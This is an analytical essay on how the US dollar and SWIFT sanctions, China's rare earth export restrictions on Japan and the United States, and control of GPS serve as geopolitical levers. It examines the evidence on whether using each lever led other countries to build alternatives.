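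The renminbi's role grew, but by much less than its share of China's cross-border transactions suggests. In early 2023 Bloomberg reported that the renminbi had overtaken the dollar in these transactions, by 48 percent to 47. The dollar's share had been 83 percent in 2010. But McDowell points out that 73 percent of the renminbi's cross-border use with China was with Hong Kong, and that much of this was investors in Shanghai and Hong Kong trading shares listed in the other city.

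A bigger problem for anyone leaving the dollar is that trade in other currencies still needs banks. In December 2023 President Biden authorized secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Over the following months, banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates delayed or refused payments for Russian customers, including payments in renminbi. The threat of sanctions therefore disrupted even trade that no longer used dollars. A Chinese bank could settle a Russian invoice in renminbi, but it wasn't willing to lose other customers who needed dollars.

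The threat of being cut off from the dollar would not deter a bank that does no business in dollars. Russia and its partners can route payments through small banks set up for this purpose, and every threat gives them another reason to do so. But such banks can't easily serve large companies that also trade with the rest of the world, so this workaround is likely to stay expensive and narrow.

### Do sanctions push other countries out of the dollar?

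As sanctions targets, Iran and Russia had unusually strong motives. To test whether the pattern is general, McDowell compiled the executive orders behind US financial sanctions (20 in force in 2000 and about 90 in 2020) and compared countries that were under sanctions, at risk of them or neither. Niazi reports that sanctioned and at-risk countries built up gold faster than the others and were more likely to reduce their use of the dollar in trade. McDowell also found that sanctions were associated with falling holdings of US Treasury bonds. The at-risk group is especially relevant here because it includes countries that were not targets themselves.

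Turkey belonged to that group for a while. US senators threatened it with sanctions in 2017 over a purchase of Russian weapons, and in 2018 the Trump administration sanctioned two of its ministers over the detention of an American pastor. Turkey bought about 300 metric tons of gold between 2017 and 2020, after years of buying none, and its holdings of US Treasury bonds collapsed. This happened even though Turkey is a NATO member and the sanctions were small, but the attempted coup in 2016 could by itself have led the government to buy gold.

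The statistics have the same problem. In *Daniel McDowell*, a review of the book, Norrlöf (2024) objects that McDowell's models leave out interest rates, trade links with the United States and countries' general tendency to keep using the currency they already use. His gold models also ignore the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, both of which made safe assets more attractive to everybody. His sanctions data cover government bodies, while his figures for Treasury bonds include private holders. These are serious omissions, and most would tend to make sanctions look more important than they were.

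*Gold as International Reserves* (Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell, 2023) found that financial sanctions by the United States, the European Union, Britain or Japan were associated with a share of gold in the sanctioned country's reserves about 2 percentage points higher. The estimate uses 1,293 country-year observations and controls for inflation, growth, public debt, trade, domestic gold production and the exchange-rate system, among other things. The difference was 4 points when several of the four imposed sanctions together, and 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero, when only one did. The paper suggests that a country sanctioned by only one of them can move its reserves into another currency, while a country sanctioned by all of them needs an asset that no foreign government issues, such as gold.

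This explanation fits Russia well, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Arslanalp and colleagues measured ounces of gold instead of gold's share of reserves, sanctions were associated with an extra 4.2 million ounces (about 130 metric tons), and sanctions by one party had a larger effect than sanctions by several. Sanctions accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in gold shares that the model explained across all countries, and 6 percent among emerging and developing ones. The economists also note that five of the ten largest one-year jumps in gold's share followed sanctions, but two of those five followed measures by Russia against Belarus and by South American blocs against Paraguay, which had nothing to do with access to dollars.

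The regression removes whatever affected all countries in a given year, so that events such as a worldwide recession do not distort the result. It would therefore also miss the effect on bystanders if the punishment of one country alarmed every other central bank equally. The 2 points measure only how targets differed from other countries, in data that end before the 2022 freeze.

Weiss (2025), in *De-Dollarization?*, doubts even the finding about targets, which he thinks probably depends on a few observations from a few countries. Weiss, an economist at the Federal Reserve, had access to confidential data on each government's purchases of American assets. He found that China, Russia and Turkey accounted for 64 percent of the gold that central banks had added since 2008, and that all three substantially cut the dollar's share of their currency reserves, which few other countries did. Poland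 was the fourth-largest buyer, and its dollar share rose from an average of 38 percent before it started buying to 41 percent in 2023. Brazil also bought gold but kept more than 80 percent of its currency reserves in dollars.

Weiss found that governments that bought more gold between 2012 and 2023 did not tend to buy fewer American assets, as they would have if they were swapping dollars for gold. The sample left out China and Russia. In 2022 and 2023, just after the freeze, governments that bought more gold tended to buy more American assets as well. This is good evidence against a general flight from the dollar, but weaker evidence that bystanders were unconcerned, because a country can keep its dollars for ordinary use and buy gold as insurance against losing them. FXStreet cites a 2023 survey by the investment firm Invesco in which a "substantial percentage" of central banks expressed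 concern about the freeze.

### The dollar's share of reserves

Most of the public argument is about one figure from the International Monetary Fund, the dollar's share of the world's foreign-exchange reserves. That share was 61.9 percent in the second quarter of 2012, just after the first Iranian cut-off (ForexLive, 2012), and 56.70 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold*, 2026). This is a fall of about five points in fourteen years, but the comparison is rough because the IMF changed its method in 2025 to include reserves whose currency countries had not disclosed. Some of the fall would also have happened without any sanctions.

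Exchange rates can change the dollar's share of reserves even when central banks sell nothing. Suppose a central bank holds $60 and euros worth $40. If the euro rises by 10 percent, the euros are worth $44 and the dollar's share drops from 60 percent to 57.7 percent. The reported share fell similarly in the second quarter of 2025, from 57.79 to 56.32 percent, and the IMF's *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) attributed nearly all of the fall to a weaker dollar.

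Headlines about gold overtaking the dollar have been similarly misleading. At the end of 2025 the world's official gold was worth $5.1 trillion, while foreign governments held $3.9 trillion of Treasury securities. *Why Gold Didn't Actually Overtake Treasury Securities* (Weiss 2026) shows that this was mainly because private investors had driven up the price of gold. Central banks probably started buying gold much faster in 2022, but they have only kept up that pace since. Foreign official investors also bought nearly $200 billion of Treasury securities, net of sales, between 2022 and April 2026.

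Other evidence is mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) finds that the stock of dollar reserves has hardly changed in ten years, while governments have built up foreign assets in state banks and pension funds that the IMF figure leaves out. The renminbi's share of reserves has stalled, according to Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell's *Our Underappreciated International Reserve System* (2025), so countries that want to diversify are not choosing the currency of America's main rival. But a survey of 90 central banks and wealth funds, reported in Mann's *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (2026), found for the first time that more planned to reduce their dollar holdings over the next decade than to increase them. Such plans are not always carried out promptly. Russia announced in 2014 that it would sell Treasury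 securities but went on holding them, though it did eventually get out.

The dollar's share of reserves is a poor measure of the lever's strength, because reserves are central banks' savings, whereas the lever works mainly through payments between companies and banks. A country could hold half its reserves in gold and still need New York banks to process the payment for every shipment of grain.

### Was Lew right?

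Lew warned in 2016 that business might leave the American financial system if sanctions became too unpredictable or lacked sufficient justification. He worried most about secondary sanctions, which even close allies saw as an attempt to apply American policy to the rest of the world. He wanted to reserve them for severe threats that ordinary sanctions had failed to address and on which there was international agreement. He said the existing alternatives were not ready to replace the dollar, and he saw the danger as a medium-term one.

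The reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 failed his test of international agreement, and the allies reacted much as he had predicted, except that they failed to escape the sanctions. The later threats against banks trading with Russia fit his argument less well. He most wanted to limit the use of secondary sanctions, but they are the measure that still works on trade that has already left the dollar. A government that followed his advice strictly would have kept more goodwill but done less damage to Russia's war economy.

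His critics are right that ten years of heavy use have not broken the dollar system. Their case is weaker on what the next use can achieve, because a worldwide average hides losses in particular places. The United States and its allies can no longer stop card payments inside Russia, and lifting the sanctions would not restore that power, because the national card operator already exists and costs little to keep. They also can't freeze the gold held in Moscow. Some of Russia's trade with China has moved permanently to renminbi, and the United States and its allies can see less of that trade than they used to.

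Cutoffs from SWIFT and the dollar have remained mostly effective at restricting payments between countries. Neither Iran's nor Russia's response has displaced the clearing banks in New York. Russia could replace its cards for domestic payments because it governs the banks on both sides. A payment abroad needs a willing bank in another country, and that bank usually stands to lose more business in New York than it can gain in Russia.

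## What happened after China restricted rare earths?

An alternative source of a raw material is harder to sustain than Russia's domestic card network, because it has to keep competing on price with the supplier its backers wanted to avoid. Investors financed several alternatives to Chinese rare earths after a dispute in 2010, but few lasted. When China restricted exports again in 2025, the United States made concessions within months.

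Rare earths are a group of 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Cerium, the most common, is used in powders for polishing glass. Yttrium is used in jet engines, medical equipment and the machines that make chips. The strongest permanent magnets, which electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need, are made with neodymium, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them working when they get hot. Cerium and neodymium are "light" rare earths, while dysprosium, terbium and yttrium count as "heavy" ones, which are scarcer and come largely from clay deposits in southern China and neighboring Myanmar.

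Many countries have rare earth ore, but refining it is difficult. The metals occur mixed together and react so similarly that a refinery needs hundreds of rounds of chemical treatment to separate them. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metal, alloy and finally magnets. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* cites International Energy Agency estimates that China produces about 61 percent of the world's rare earths and processes 92 percent. A new mine elsewhere doesn't help much if its ore has to go to China for refining. Vietnam produced 3,800 tons of rare earth oxides in 2022, and China bought all of it, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*.

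### Was there an embargo in 2010?

On September 7, 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on September 19. Two days later, Japanese importers reported that their rare earth shipments from China had stopped. *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, by Wang, Cook and Teixeira, describes a Japanese government survey from that month in which all 31 companies that traded rare earths had run into obstacles. Japan released the captain on September 25. Chinese customs offices began clearing some shipments a few days later, but delays lasted into November and also affected some cargoes bound for the United States and Europe. China denied imposing an embargo.

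China had already cut supplies to every country that summer. *Case study Rare earth elements* reports that China's export quotas fell from 50,145 tons in 2009 to 30,258 in 2010, with a particularly sharp cut in July, two months before the collision. By autumn exporters had nearly used up the year's allowance. The French institute Ifri pointed out at the time that shipments to Japan could therefore have fallen for reasons unrelated to the captain.

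Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz, two economists from Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, later reexamined the trade figures and questioned to what extent there had been an embargo. The database lists the episode as an export ban from September 21 to November 20. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* had asked the same question in 2013. The skeptics' main evidence is that monthly figures for broad categories of rare earths show no obvious disruption.

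Wang and colleagues think the monthly totals are too coarse. A monthly total can hide a stoppage of a week or two, and it combines cheap cerium with scarce heavy metals. If the total is in dollars, rising prices can also hide a fall in tonnage. Traders did not expect exporters to run out of quota until late October, and they said even producers with plenty of quota left had stopped selling. On balance, the survey and the traders' accounts are better evidence than the monthly totals, so shipments probably did stall. It is less clear who stalled them. Japanese officials believed the central government had given an order, while China's commerce minister suggested companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism.

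Japan had reason to prepare for another cut-off whether or not Beijing ordered the first one. If the skeptics are right that Beijing never gave an order, China lost customers over something it had not done, and a policy of never using the lever would not have prevented that. A controller that wants to preserve a lever therefore has to worry about ordinary customs delays that coincide with a dispute. China's denial also made it harder to reassure customers, because a government that insists it never cut them off can't easily explain what would make it do so again, or promise that it won't.

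### Japan's response

By October 3 Japanese officials were discussing new mines with Mongolia, and within a couple of months they were exploring projects in California, Australia and Indonesia. In 2011 Japan put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company with a mine at Mount Weld and a refinery under construction in Malaysia. When JOGMEC, Japan's state resources agency, finances a project like this, Japanese companies get the right to part of the output. Manufacturers built up stocks, recycled more and redesigned products. Some glassmakers replaced cerium polishing powders with zirconium ones, according to Seaman (2012).

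Some of this would have happened anyway. Seaman notes that reducing the need for rare earths had been a research priority in Japan for the better part of five years, so that work began well before the collision. Lynas was also developing its mine before then. Rising prices gave buyers everywhere a further reason to economize. Human Progress reports that cerium rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011. Tighter quotas and panic buying can explain this 36-fold rise in the price of the most abundant rare earth, but a dispute with one customer can't.

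The effect of the dispute itself shows most clearly in Japan's hurried diplomacy and public funding for Lynas, since other countries faced the same quotas and prices and did less. The comparison is imperfect because Japan is the world's largest importer of rare earth metals and had the most to lose.

Estimates vary on how far Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell. Seaman calculated from customs data that 82 percent of Japan's rare earths came directly from China in 2010. Takshashila Institution's *Why China's economic coercion did not work with Japan* (2026) puts the share above 90 percent in 2010 and at 60 to 70 percent by 2025. CSIS gives 63 percent for rare earth metals in 2024, with another 32 percent from Vietnam, where some refineries may rely on Chinese material. *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* (The Economist, December 2025) reports that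 the share had crept back up to around 70 percent because demand was outgrowing the new supply. Fifteen years of effort reduced Japan's dependence by between 12 and 30 percentage points, depending on the figures used.

### How cheap supply brought buyers back

The price spike ended within a few years. Buyers had driven prices up by filling their inventories, and prices plunged once they had enough, according to Conversable Economist's *The Rare Earths Shortage* (2015), which summarizes work by the political scientist Eugene Gholz. Chinese exporters also got around the quotas with the same tricks they normally used against foreign trade barriers, according to Beattie's *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly* (2015). The World Trade Organization ruled against China's restrictions, but Beattie thinks the market did more than the ruling to defeat them.

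Falling prices helped manufacturers but badly hurt new mines. Suppose a mine needs $60 a kilogram to cover its costs. Investors are eager to finance it when the price is $150, but by the time it opens the price has dropped to $40, and it loses $20 on every kilogram. This is roughly what happened to Molycorp, an American company that borrowed heavily to revive the Mountain Pass mine in California, once the world's main source of rare earths. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in June 2015. Later owners reopened the mine as MP Materials, but for years they sent its ore to China for refining, so the United States still depended on China.

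Lynas survived the same slump with help from its Japanese lenders, who eased its loan terms, but it is still at a disadvantage. The New York Times' *How Japan Built a Rare-Earth Supply Chain Without China* reports that local opposition and lawsuits delayed the Malaysian refinery by months, while Chinese plants are often lightly regulated and some operate illegally. An executive at Sojitz, the Japanese trading house that works with Lynas, called the resulting cost gap "absolutely unbridgeable" without public support. Missile makers might pay extra for a safer supply, as The Economist's article observes, but companies in competitive consumer markets probably won't.

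A controller can therefore regain leverage by selling cheaply again. Low prices make alternative supplies more expensive to maintain, and a few years without disruption make them seem less necessary. Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (November 2010) asked whether the return of normal trade would lull rich countries back into dependence, and outside Japan it largely did.

China may not have planned this. Some of the cheap supply came from smugglers defying Beijing, and lax environmental rules had kept costs low long before the dispute. But the Chinese government learned from 2010. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, the government brought a fragmented industry under tighter state control and began to recognize that its dominance could serve foreign policy. The episode made one important customer somewhat less dependent on China, but it also left China better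 equipped to use the lever again.

### The controls of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods. China responded by requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. In mid-May, after the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips, China stopped rare earth exports entirely, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. The stoppage applied to every country, and Suzuki had to suspend production of its Swift car even though Japan was not involved in the dispute.

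In June China agreed to issue licenses and the United States lifted its newest export restrictions. This truce lasted until late September, when the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its lists. Two weeks later China announced much broader controls of its own, adding five more rare earths and claiming authority over products made in other countries from Chinese material. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, and each government suspended its latest measures for a year.

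China had now used the lever to win American concessions twice in six months. If the 2010 dispute had badly weakened the lever, Washington would have had less reason to bargain.

When the one-year suspension ran out in November 2026, China extended it by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The extension covers the October 2025 measures, while the April 2025 licenses for the other seven metals remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reports that later in November China extended a separate suspension of controls on minerals for the United States into 2027. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen but reached no new agreement on rare earths,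 according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

A two-month extension gives little assurance to someone deciding whether to build a refinery that will take years to finish. Plentiful supply may reassure them more. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) found that China exported rare earth magnets at a higher rate in the six months after the Busan truce than in any of the previous four years, but other countries did not share equally in the increase.

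### Japan cut off again

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would justify a military response. On January 6, 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Japan if they could add to its military capabilities. CSIS found that rare earth shipments to Japan fell 78 percent in the first two months.

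Later figures show how much the effect varied by product. The Chinese customs data below come from China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026) and 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026), a Russian state agency's report of a story by Japan's Kyodo news agency. The Japanese import data come from Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026).

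| Product | Supplier | Period in 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium oxide | China | January to September | −98% |
| Dysprosium raw material | All countries | January to June | −82% |
| Yttrium | All countries | January to June | −74% |
| Rare earth compounds | China | August | −48% |
| Rare earth magnets | China | July | −52% |
| Rare earth magnets | China | August | −17% |
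| Rare earth metals | China | August | −11% |

Japan had spent fifteen years preparing for restrictions like these, so 2026 is a good test of how much the preparation helped. The evidence is most encouraging for yttrium. China sent Japan only 18 tons of yttrium oxide in nine months, down from 887, yet Japan imported 204 tons of yttrium from all countries in the first six months alone. The two figures may not cover exactly the same products, but the gap is large enough to suggest that other suppliers provided most of the yttrium Japan could still get. Some of it may have originally come from China. Judging from customs data, China's exports of yttrium oxide to everyone except Japan rose from about 375 tons to 916, although the earlier figure was low because of the 2025 controls.

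Stockpiles and recycling also helped. The components maker TDK had trouble buying materials but kept its factories running from stock, according to Reuters' *Japan's TDK says affected by China rare earth curbs, making diversification push* (2026). China also stopped shipping some forms of tungsten, a hard metal (not a rare earth) used in cutting tools. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reports that Mitsubishi Materials was already getting about 70 percent of its tungsten raw material from scrap. Japanese metal companies had turned to recycling after 2010, so this is a fairly direct case of an earlier cut-off making a later one less effective.

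These measures mostly postponed the problem. By July Reuters had found signs in company filings that shortages were beginning to affect the wider economy, though share prices were at record highs and business confidence was strong. In October Japanese officials and trading executives warned that a lack of yttrium could disrupt car, defense and chip production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). The Japanese government publicly denied that yttrium was about to run out, but its officials were asking the United States to help persuade China to relax the controls.

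The Straits Times judged the new restrictions less severe than those of 2010, so the figures for the two periods aren't directly comparable. China doesn't control exports of light rare earths, and those continued without major disruption. Lynas produced almost entirely light rare earths and separated no dysprosium until 2025, so the restrictions have hardly tested the largest part of Japan's diversification. China may have left light rare earths alone partly because Japan could now buy them elsewhere. If so, the investment in Lynas did reduce the range of exports China could use as a lever, but no figure for 2026 shows that loss.

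Japan relied on China for an average of 60 to 70 percent of its rare earths, but it had almost no other supplier for a few of the metals. A supplier's power rises steeply as its share approaches 100 percent, so China could do a great deal of damage by restricting those few.

Japan resisted China's demands for longer this time. In 2010 it released the captain four days after the halt began. In June 2026, Takaichi was still refusing to retract the remarks she had made seven months earlier. Diversification may have helped Japan hold out, but the demands were not comparable, because sending one fisherman home is easier for a government than disowning its position on Taiwan.

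### Paying to keep the alternatives open

Governments have begun to subsidize mines and refineries in ways that should hold up if prices fall again. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, enough to make it the largest shareholder, with about 15 percent. For ten years, it also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the two main magnet metals, and the government pays the difference when the market price is lower.

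With this guarantee, Molycorp might have survived. A drop in the Chinese price now costs the US government money instead of closing the mine. At a market price of $60, the government would pay $300 million a year on 6,000 tons, which is about what Mountain Pass is designed to produce annually.

MP Materials expects to start up a second magnet factory in 2028, which would bring its capacity to 10,000 tons of magnets a year. The guaranteed price applies only to light rare earths, but the department also agreed to lend the company $150 million for equipment to separate heavy ones. Japan is funding heavy rare earth refining too. In 2025 JOGMEC and the Japanese company Iwatani committed €110 million to a refinery in southwestern France. Its developer planned to open it at the end of 2026, and JOGMEC and Iwatani expected it to meet about a fifth of Japan's future demand for dysprosium and terbium.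 Shin-Etsu, a Japanese chemical company, plans a rare earth plant in Fukui Prefecture to expand domestic smelting (Wang, 2026, *Shin-Etsu plans rare earth plant in Japan to counter China supply curbs*). Japan is considering its own price floors.

The G7 countries have pledged to rely on no single country for more than 60 percent of their rare earths by 2030. Japan was already close to that level in 2024, but two years later it still ran short of yttrium and dysprosium, which are heavy rare earths. The G7 could meet its target by finding new suppliers of light rare earths alone, and it would remain just as exposed to restrictions on the heavy ones.

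## Why did other countries build alternatives to GPS?

Unlike China, which lost rare earth customers after shipments to them had stopped, the United States lost its near-monopoly on satellite navigation without ever cutting off an ally, as far as anyone has shown. The countries that built rival systems could already use GPS for free.

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of satellites, run by the US military, that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the time the signal took to arrive, and with four satellites it can calculate its own position. Receivers don't send anything back, so the military can't see who is using GPS. It also can't cut off one user of the public signal the way a New York bank can drop one customer. It can only make the signal worse for everyone in an area or worldwide.

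### Two ways to spoil the signal

Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the public GPS signal everywhere, through a feature called Selective Availability. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) describes a random error that shifted a receiver's calculated position by up to about 100 meters. The military could not limit the feature to one region, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on the US government's GPS website.

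Civilians found a way around the deliberate error in GPS. A radio station that knows its exact location can compare it with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference. If GPS puts the station 60 meters too far east, nearby receivers are probably 60 meters too far east as well and can correct for it. Real systems correct the signal from each satellite separately. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, so one part of the American government was removing an error that another part had added. This was partly a case of a lever weakening because it was used, but the corrections also removed unintentional errors, so ships and surveyors would have wanted them anyway.

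The other lever is regional denial. The military jams the public signal over a battlefield, while its own forces navigate by encrypted signals. Navigation in the rest of the world is unaffected. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, President Clinton (2000) said that the United States had demonstrated the ability to deny signals regionally.

In *GPS versus Galileo*, Beidleman (2006) writes that the United States never withdrew GPS during a war or crisis, and never degraded it beyond the usual 100 meters. It also left Selective Availability off during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Beidleman was a US Air Force officer who had worked with GPS, so he was well informed but not neutral. Brief jamming in a war zone might also never have become public.

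### Who built what, and when

| System | Work began | First satellite | Full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Soviet Union, later Russia) | 1970s | 1982 | 1995, and again in 2011 after a collapse |
| BeiDou (China) | Studies in the 1980s, program in 1994 | 2000 | China in 2000, worldwide in 2020 |
| Galileo (European Union) | Studies in the 1980s, formal proposal in 1999 | 2005 (a test satellite) | Initial worldwide service in 2016 |
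| NavIC (India, regional) | Approved in 2006 | 2013 | Not yet |

The Soviet Union built GLONASS mainly to guide bombers and missiles against the United States and its allies, according to Beidleman. It would hardly have relied on American satellites for that, however accurate the public signal was. So American restrictions didn't cause the Soviet Union to build GLONASS, and any reach the United States lost to it was lost without the United States using its lever. GLONASS also needed upkeep. Satellites wear out, and when Russia couldn't afford to replace them in the 1990s, the system shrank to a handful of satellites before the government paid to restore it.

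China's motives were partly military too. *Development of the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System* dates the first Chinese studies to the 1980s and the start of the program to 1994. China began studying a second generation in 1999 and building it in 2004. In *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, Chan reports that the second generation cost billions of yuan and that Chinese officers repeatedly justified it by saying the United States could deny them GPS.

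Europe's reasons are the best documented, because its officials had to persuade a dozen or so governments to pay. In *Galileo* (1999), its proposal for the system, the European Commission worried that Europe's transport safety would depend on a system outside its control. It also feared that the United States might one day charge for GPS, when it would be "perhaps impossible to develop alternatives quickly." Governments in Clayton and colleagues' model face the same problem, since they have to choose how much to depend on the hegemon before it makes any demand. The Commission also wanted European companies to have a share of a market that it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. It put the cost of Galileo at €2.2 to €2.9 billion, but by the time Beidleman wrote, the planned cost was €3.6 billion.

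American officials found it hard to believe that the United States would shut off GPS for Europe. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, puts the likelihood at nil and says that many Americans therefore suspected Europe of wanting commercial gain or some control over US military activity. But under the pL > F rule, even a very small chance of a cut-off can justify an alternative if the loss would be large enough. Galileo's backers also expected to recover much of their money through jobs, sales and better reception in cities and the far north, which made the net cost of insurance lower than the price of the satellites. Prestige mattered too. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without Galileo Europeans would become "vassals" of the United States.

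The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the chief reason for building the system and compares the decision to the earlier ones to build Ariane rockets and Airbus planes. Europe built Airbus even though nobody had cut it off from airliners, so it might have built Galileo even if it had trusted Washington completely.

Japan also depended on GPS but didn't set out to build a rival. Lewis describes its planned system as a regional supplement that would improve GPS reception where the signal was poor. Japan agreed with the United States in 1998 to cooperate on satellite navigation, and designed its system to be fully compatible with GPS and provide no military services. Dependence alone, then, doesn't always lead a country to build a competing system. Europe had greater ambitions to act independently, and China had reason to think it might one day fight the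 United States, which ran GPS.

### The lost missiles and the refused request

Two popular stories give BeiDou and NavIC a more dramatic origin, in which the United States did use its lever.

The story behind China's alternative to GPS comes from the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan as a warning. A retired senior military official told Chan that the first missile hit its target but the army lost track of the second and third. He blamed the loss on the United States denying access to GPS and called the episode an "unforgettable humiliation."

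This evidence is thin. Chan doesn't name the official, who was speaking more than a decade later, and losing track of a missile doesn't show who caused the loss. The United States couldn't have used Selective Availability against missiles in one place, so it would have had to jam the signal near their path. The article also wrongly attributes the crisis to a proposal for "state-to-state" relations that Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, didn't make until 1999. Most importantly, China started BeiDou two years before the crisis, so the missiles can't explain the system's first generation, though they may have strengthened the case for the second.

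Another story fits the dates better. Frank Chen, a journalist at the South China Morning Post, writes that the United States jammed the GPS of the Chinese cargo ship Yinhe, leaving it stranded in international waters. That was in 1993, a year before China's satellite navigation program began, but Chinese engineers had been studying the technology since the 1980s.

The evidence for India's story is weaker still. In the 1999 Kargil war, Indian troops fought Pakistani forces who had occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. ThePrint's *India’s NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) repeats the usual account, that the United States refused to give India GPS data showing where the Pakistanis were. GPS could not have provided this, because it only shows the owner of a receiver where that receiver is. India may have asked for something different,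 such as satellite photographs or the encrypted military signal, and been turned down. But Lele (2016), an Indian defense analyst, found only a few media references to a denial and no official information in open sources. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites a Times of India article from 2014, fifteen years after the war, for the claim that the United States "reportedly" refused.

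The public signal seems to have worked throughout the war. Sahaas (2025), an Indian blog that repeats the story of the refusal, also mentions that Indian pilots flew missions with handheld GPS receivers. The Indian government approved NavIC only in 2006, which is slow for a response to a wartime emergency.

The Kargil story may still have helped NavIC survive, because people can act on a cut-off they believe happened even if it didn't. Japan, for example, invested in new rare earth mines after 2010 without knowing whether Beijing had ordered an embargo. But neither the missiles nor Kargil is good evidence that using the GPS lever created a competitor.

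### Why Washington stopped

Clinton had promised in 1996 to end Selective Availability within ten years. He ended it on May 1, 2000, well before most people in the industry expected. He cited the benefits to civilian users, who would get positions up to ten times more accurate, and an assessment that the change would have minimal effect on national security. The military could deny the signal regionally instead, and Selective Availability had nearly stopped working as a lever because differential correction had already made the added error largely irrelevant to the users who needed the most precision.

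The Clinton administration also hoped to discourage competitors by ending Selective Availability. Lewis writes that a major reason for the decision was fear that the policy made people doubt American reliability and gave other countries a reason to build their own systems. According to Aviation Today, one theory on the internet at the time was that Clinton wanted to undercut "those upstart Europeans."

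There is little sign that European support for Galileo weakened after Selective Availability ended, which suggests that Selective Availability was not Europe's main grievance. CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue* reports that the Commission proposed moving on to development later that year. In March 2002 the Commission was still warning against dependence on the American "monopoly," according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002), and European governments approved the project that month.

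Part of the problem was that the promise was easy to reverse. The Defense Department was understood to have kept the right to turn the jitter back on, and Europeans pointed out that it still could. The United States fixed this in September 2007, when it decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. This was a much better assurance than the statement of intent in 2000, because a future president could withdraw that statement but couldn't turn on a feature the satellites didn't have. However, it came five years after Europe had committed itself to Galileo.

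An earlier assurance of the same kind might not have been enough either, because Europe also wanted a share of control. The Commission had said it would consider a joint system if it got firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in running the system. The United States refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. Lewis doubts that even a larger foreign role in GPS would have overcome Europe's desire for independence.

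A more accurate free signal probably made Galileo harder to finance. The Commission had hoped that private companies would pay for part of it, but recognized that public money was necessary as long as GPS was free. Galileo began offering services sixteen years after Clinton's decision. Much of that delay came from cost disputes and trouble organizing the project, so restraint may have slowed Galileo a little, but it clearly didn't stop it.

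### The agreement of 2004

By then the Pentagon was more worried about jamming than about competition. In a war it would want to jam the public GPS signal and all of Galileo's signals, so that the enemy could use neither. AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007) explains that Galileo's designers had put one of their main signals on the same frequency as M-code, the Pentagon's new encrypted signal. They hadn't known M-code's frequency. Jamming Galileo would therefore have jammed American forces' own signal too. In December 2001 the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defense ministers to object, according to AFP (2001).

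If Galileo had kept that frequency, it would have had some protection against American jamming, and some people in Washington suspected Europe had planned this. Instead, the two sides signed a deal in June 2004. Europe moved its signals to either side of M-code, and both sides agreed to use a common design for their free civilian signals so one receiver could easily combine them. BBC News reported that the new arrangement let each side block the other's signal over a battlefield while leaving it working everywhere else. The two sides also promised to consult each other before making any civilian navigation system compulsory, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*.

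The United States first argued that Europe didn't need Galileo, and then that Galileo should be part of GPS. Lewis says the United States recognized in 2003 that it couldn't stop the Europeans. By accepting Galileo, it kept the narrower power it cared about most. China was not a party to the agreement.

### What reach is left

If the United States switched off public GPS, many phone users would hardly notice. EurAsian Times' *Backstabbed During Pakistan War, India ‘Ditches’ US GPS* notes that several smartphones, including the iPhone, can also use the Russian, European, Japanese and Chinese systems. Equipment that relies only on GPS would fail, and a good deal of it is in the United States. Beidleman writes that when operators once took a single satellite out of service for maintenance, a group of cash machines and a communications network that got their timing from it stopped working.

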